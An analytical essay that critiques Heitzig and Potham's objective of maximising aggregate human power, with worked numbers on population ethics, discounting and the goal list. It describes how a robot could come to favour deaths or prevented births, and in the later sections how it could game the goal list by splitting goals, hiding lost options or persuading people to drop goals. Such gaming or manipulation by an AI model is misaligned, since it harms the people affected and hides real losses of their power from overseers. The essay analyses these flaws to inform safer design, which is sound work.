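Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that large settings are likely to raise questions of population ethics, including who counts as human. They leave these questions open, but the aggregate depends heavily on the answers. With ξ at 1, a single person with 1 bit gives an aggregate of 1. Adding a second person with 1 bit lowers it to 0, even though the first person still has 1 bit.

This follows from two of the axioms, whatever number is chosen. One requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave the aggregate unchanged, and the other requires the aggregate to increase with each person's power. Adding anyone with less than unlimited power therefore lowers it. To keep the aggregate at 1, two people would need 2 bits each, and a thousand people would need nearly 11 bits each.

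How the robot values a birth or a death therefore depends on how the designer defines the set of people. Suppose there are two people with 1 bit of power each. The table shows the aggregate now, after one of them dies, and after the birth of a third person who also has 1 bit. If the set includes dead or unborn people, they have 0 bits.

| Who counts | Now | After a death | After a birth |
|---|---|---|---|
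| Whoever is alive | 0 | 1 | −0.58 |
| The two original people, alive or dead | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |
| All three, including the dead and unborn | −1 | −1.32 | −0.58 |

Under the first rule, the robot has a reason to let people die and to prevent births. Under the second, it protects the two original people, and a birth matters only if it affects them. Under the third, it has a reason to prevent the death and to promote the birth, but someone must decide in advance which possible people are on the list. In practice, these effects can be smaller or larger because a birth or a death also changes other people's power.

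Averaging instead of summing would remove the penalty for having more people, but the robot could still gain from the death of whoever had the least power. Averaging would also violate the axiom about people with unlimited power.

The dead have 0 bits of power only if every state must satisfy some goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop that requirement in their own work, so a person who can attain nothing has a power of minus infinity. If Heitzig and Potham's aggregate counted the dead this way, one death would make it minus infinity too. The robot could then no longer distinguish between one death and a million, or between actions that each carried any risk of a death.

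The treatment of time raises a similar problem. A longer future lowers the score because every moment adds a positive amount to the sum inside L. With η and ρ at 1 and γ_r at 0.9, an endless future with one person at 1 bit scores −2.32. If a catastrophe is a final state where the sum stops, a future that ends at once with 0 bits scores 0, so the robot prefers it. The designer can prevent this by making the final state repeat forever, as Heitzig and Potham do with the destroyed robot. The catastrophe then scores −3.32, and the robot avoids it.

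### Gaming the list of goals

A robot that maximises this objective can also gain from changes to the list of goals. Suppose a person can reach only one room. If being in that room is one goal, they have 0 bits of power. If the list instead contains 1,024 separate spots in the room and they can reach any of them with certainty, they have 10 bits, ignoring discounting, even though their situation is the same.

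Whether a robot can exploit this depends on its influence over the list. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from how language models represent states of the world and human goals. An AI that helped train such a model, or chose its level of detail, could favour lists with many versions of whatever people can already do. Heitzig and Potham warn of "convenient" but inaccurate world models and goal lists that lead to wishful thinking.

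Revising the list of goals can also hide a loss. Suppose a person can attain four goals with certainty, which gives them 2 bits of power, and one of the four is to live without the robot's help. If the robot makes that goal impossible, their power falls to 1.58 bits. If someone then splits one of the remaining goals into two, their power returns to 2 bits. Removing the lost goal from the list does not change this figure, because the axioms require that unattainable goals add nothing.

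Heitzig and Potham suggest an extension in which the robot could start with no idea of what people want, learn from them over time, and weight each goal by the probability that the person holds it. This would also let the robot raise a person's measured power by changing what they want. Suppose a person is equally likely to have either of two goals, one certainly attainable and one impossible. Their weighted power is log₂ 0.5, or −1 bit. The robot can raise it to 0 by making the second goal attainable, or by persuading them to stop wanting it. The formula favours persuasion if that is easier. The original version does not reward such persuasion, because it gives every listed goal the same weight.

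If every state of the world counts as a goal instead, and people plan one step at a time, Heitzig and Potham's formula for individual power no longer needs a separate list:

2^(I(s)) = 1 + γ_h^ζ × Σ Pr(s′)^ζ × 2^(I(s′)), summing over the next states s′

Pr(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ when the person tries to. Using single states as goals again gives value to switches that nobody needs, and it also makes the score depend on how finely the model describes the world. Suppose the model starts recording whether a speck of dust is on the left or right of a table. If the person can choose the side, each final outcome becomes two attainable goals, and the score rises by one bit. If chance decides, each outcome becomes two goals with half the probability, and with ζ at 2 the score falls by one bit. The 2025 paper had rejected single states as goals partly because they cause problems when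 a model becomes more detailed.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say their planned companion manuscript will include an "architectural repair" for such gaming, but their preprint does not describe it. Designers could fix the list before deployment and prevent the robot from changing it. That would stop the robot from splitting or dropping goals, but the list would then miss any goals that people formed later.
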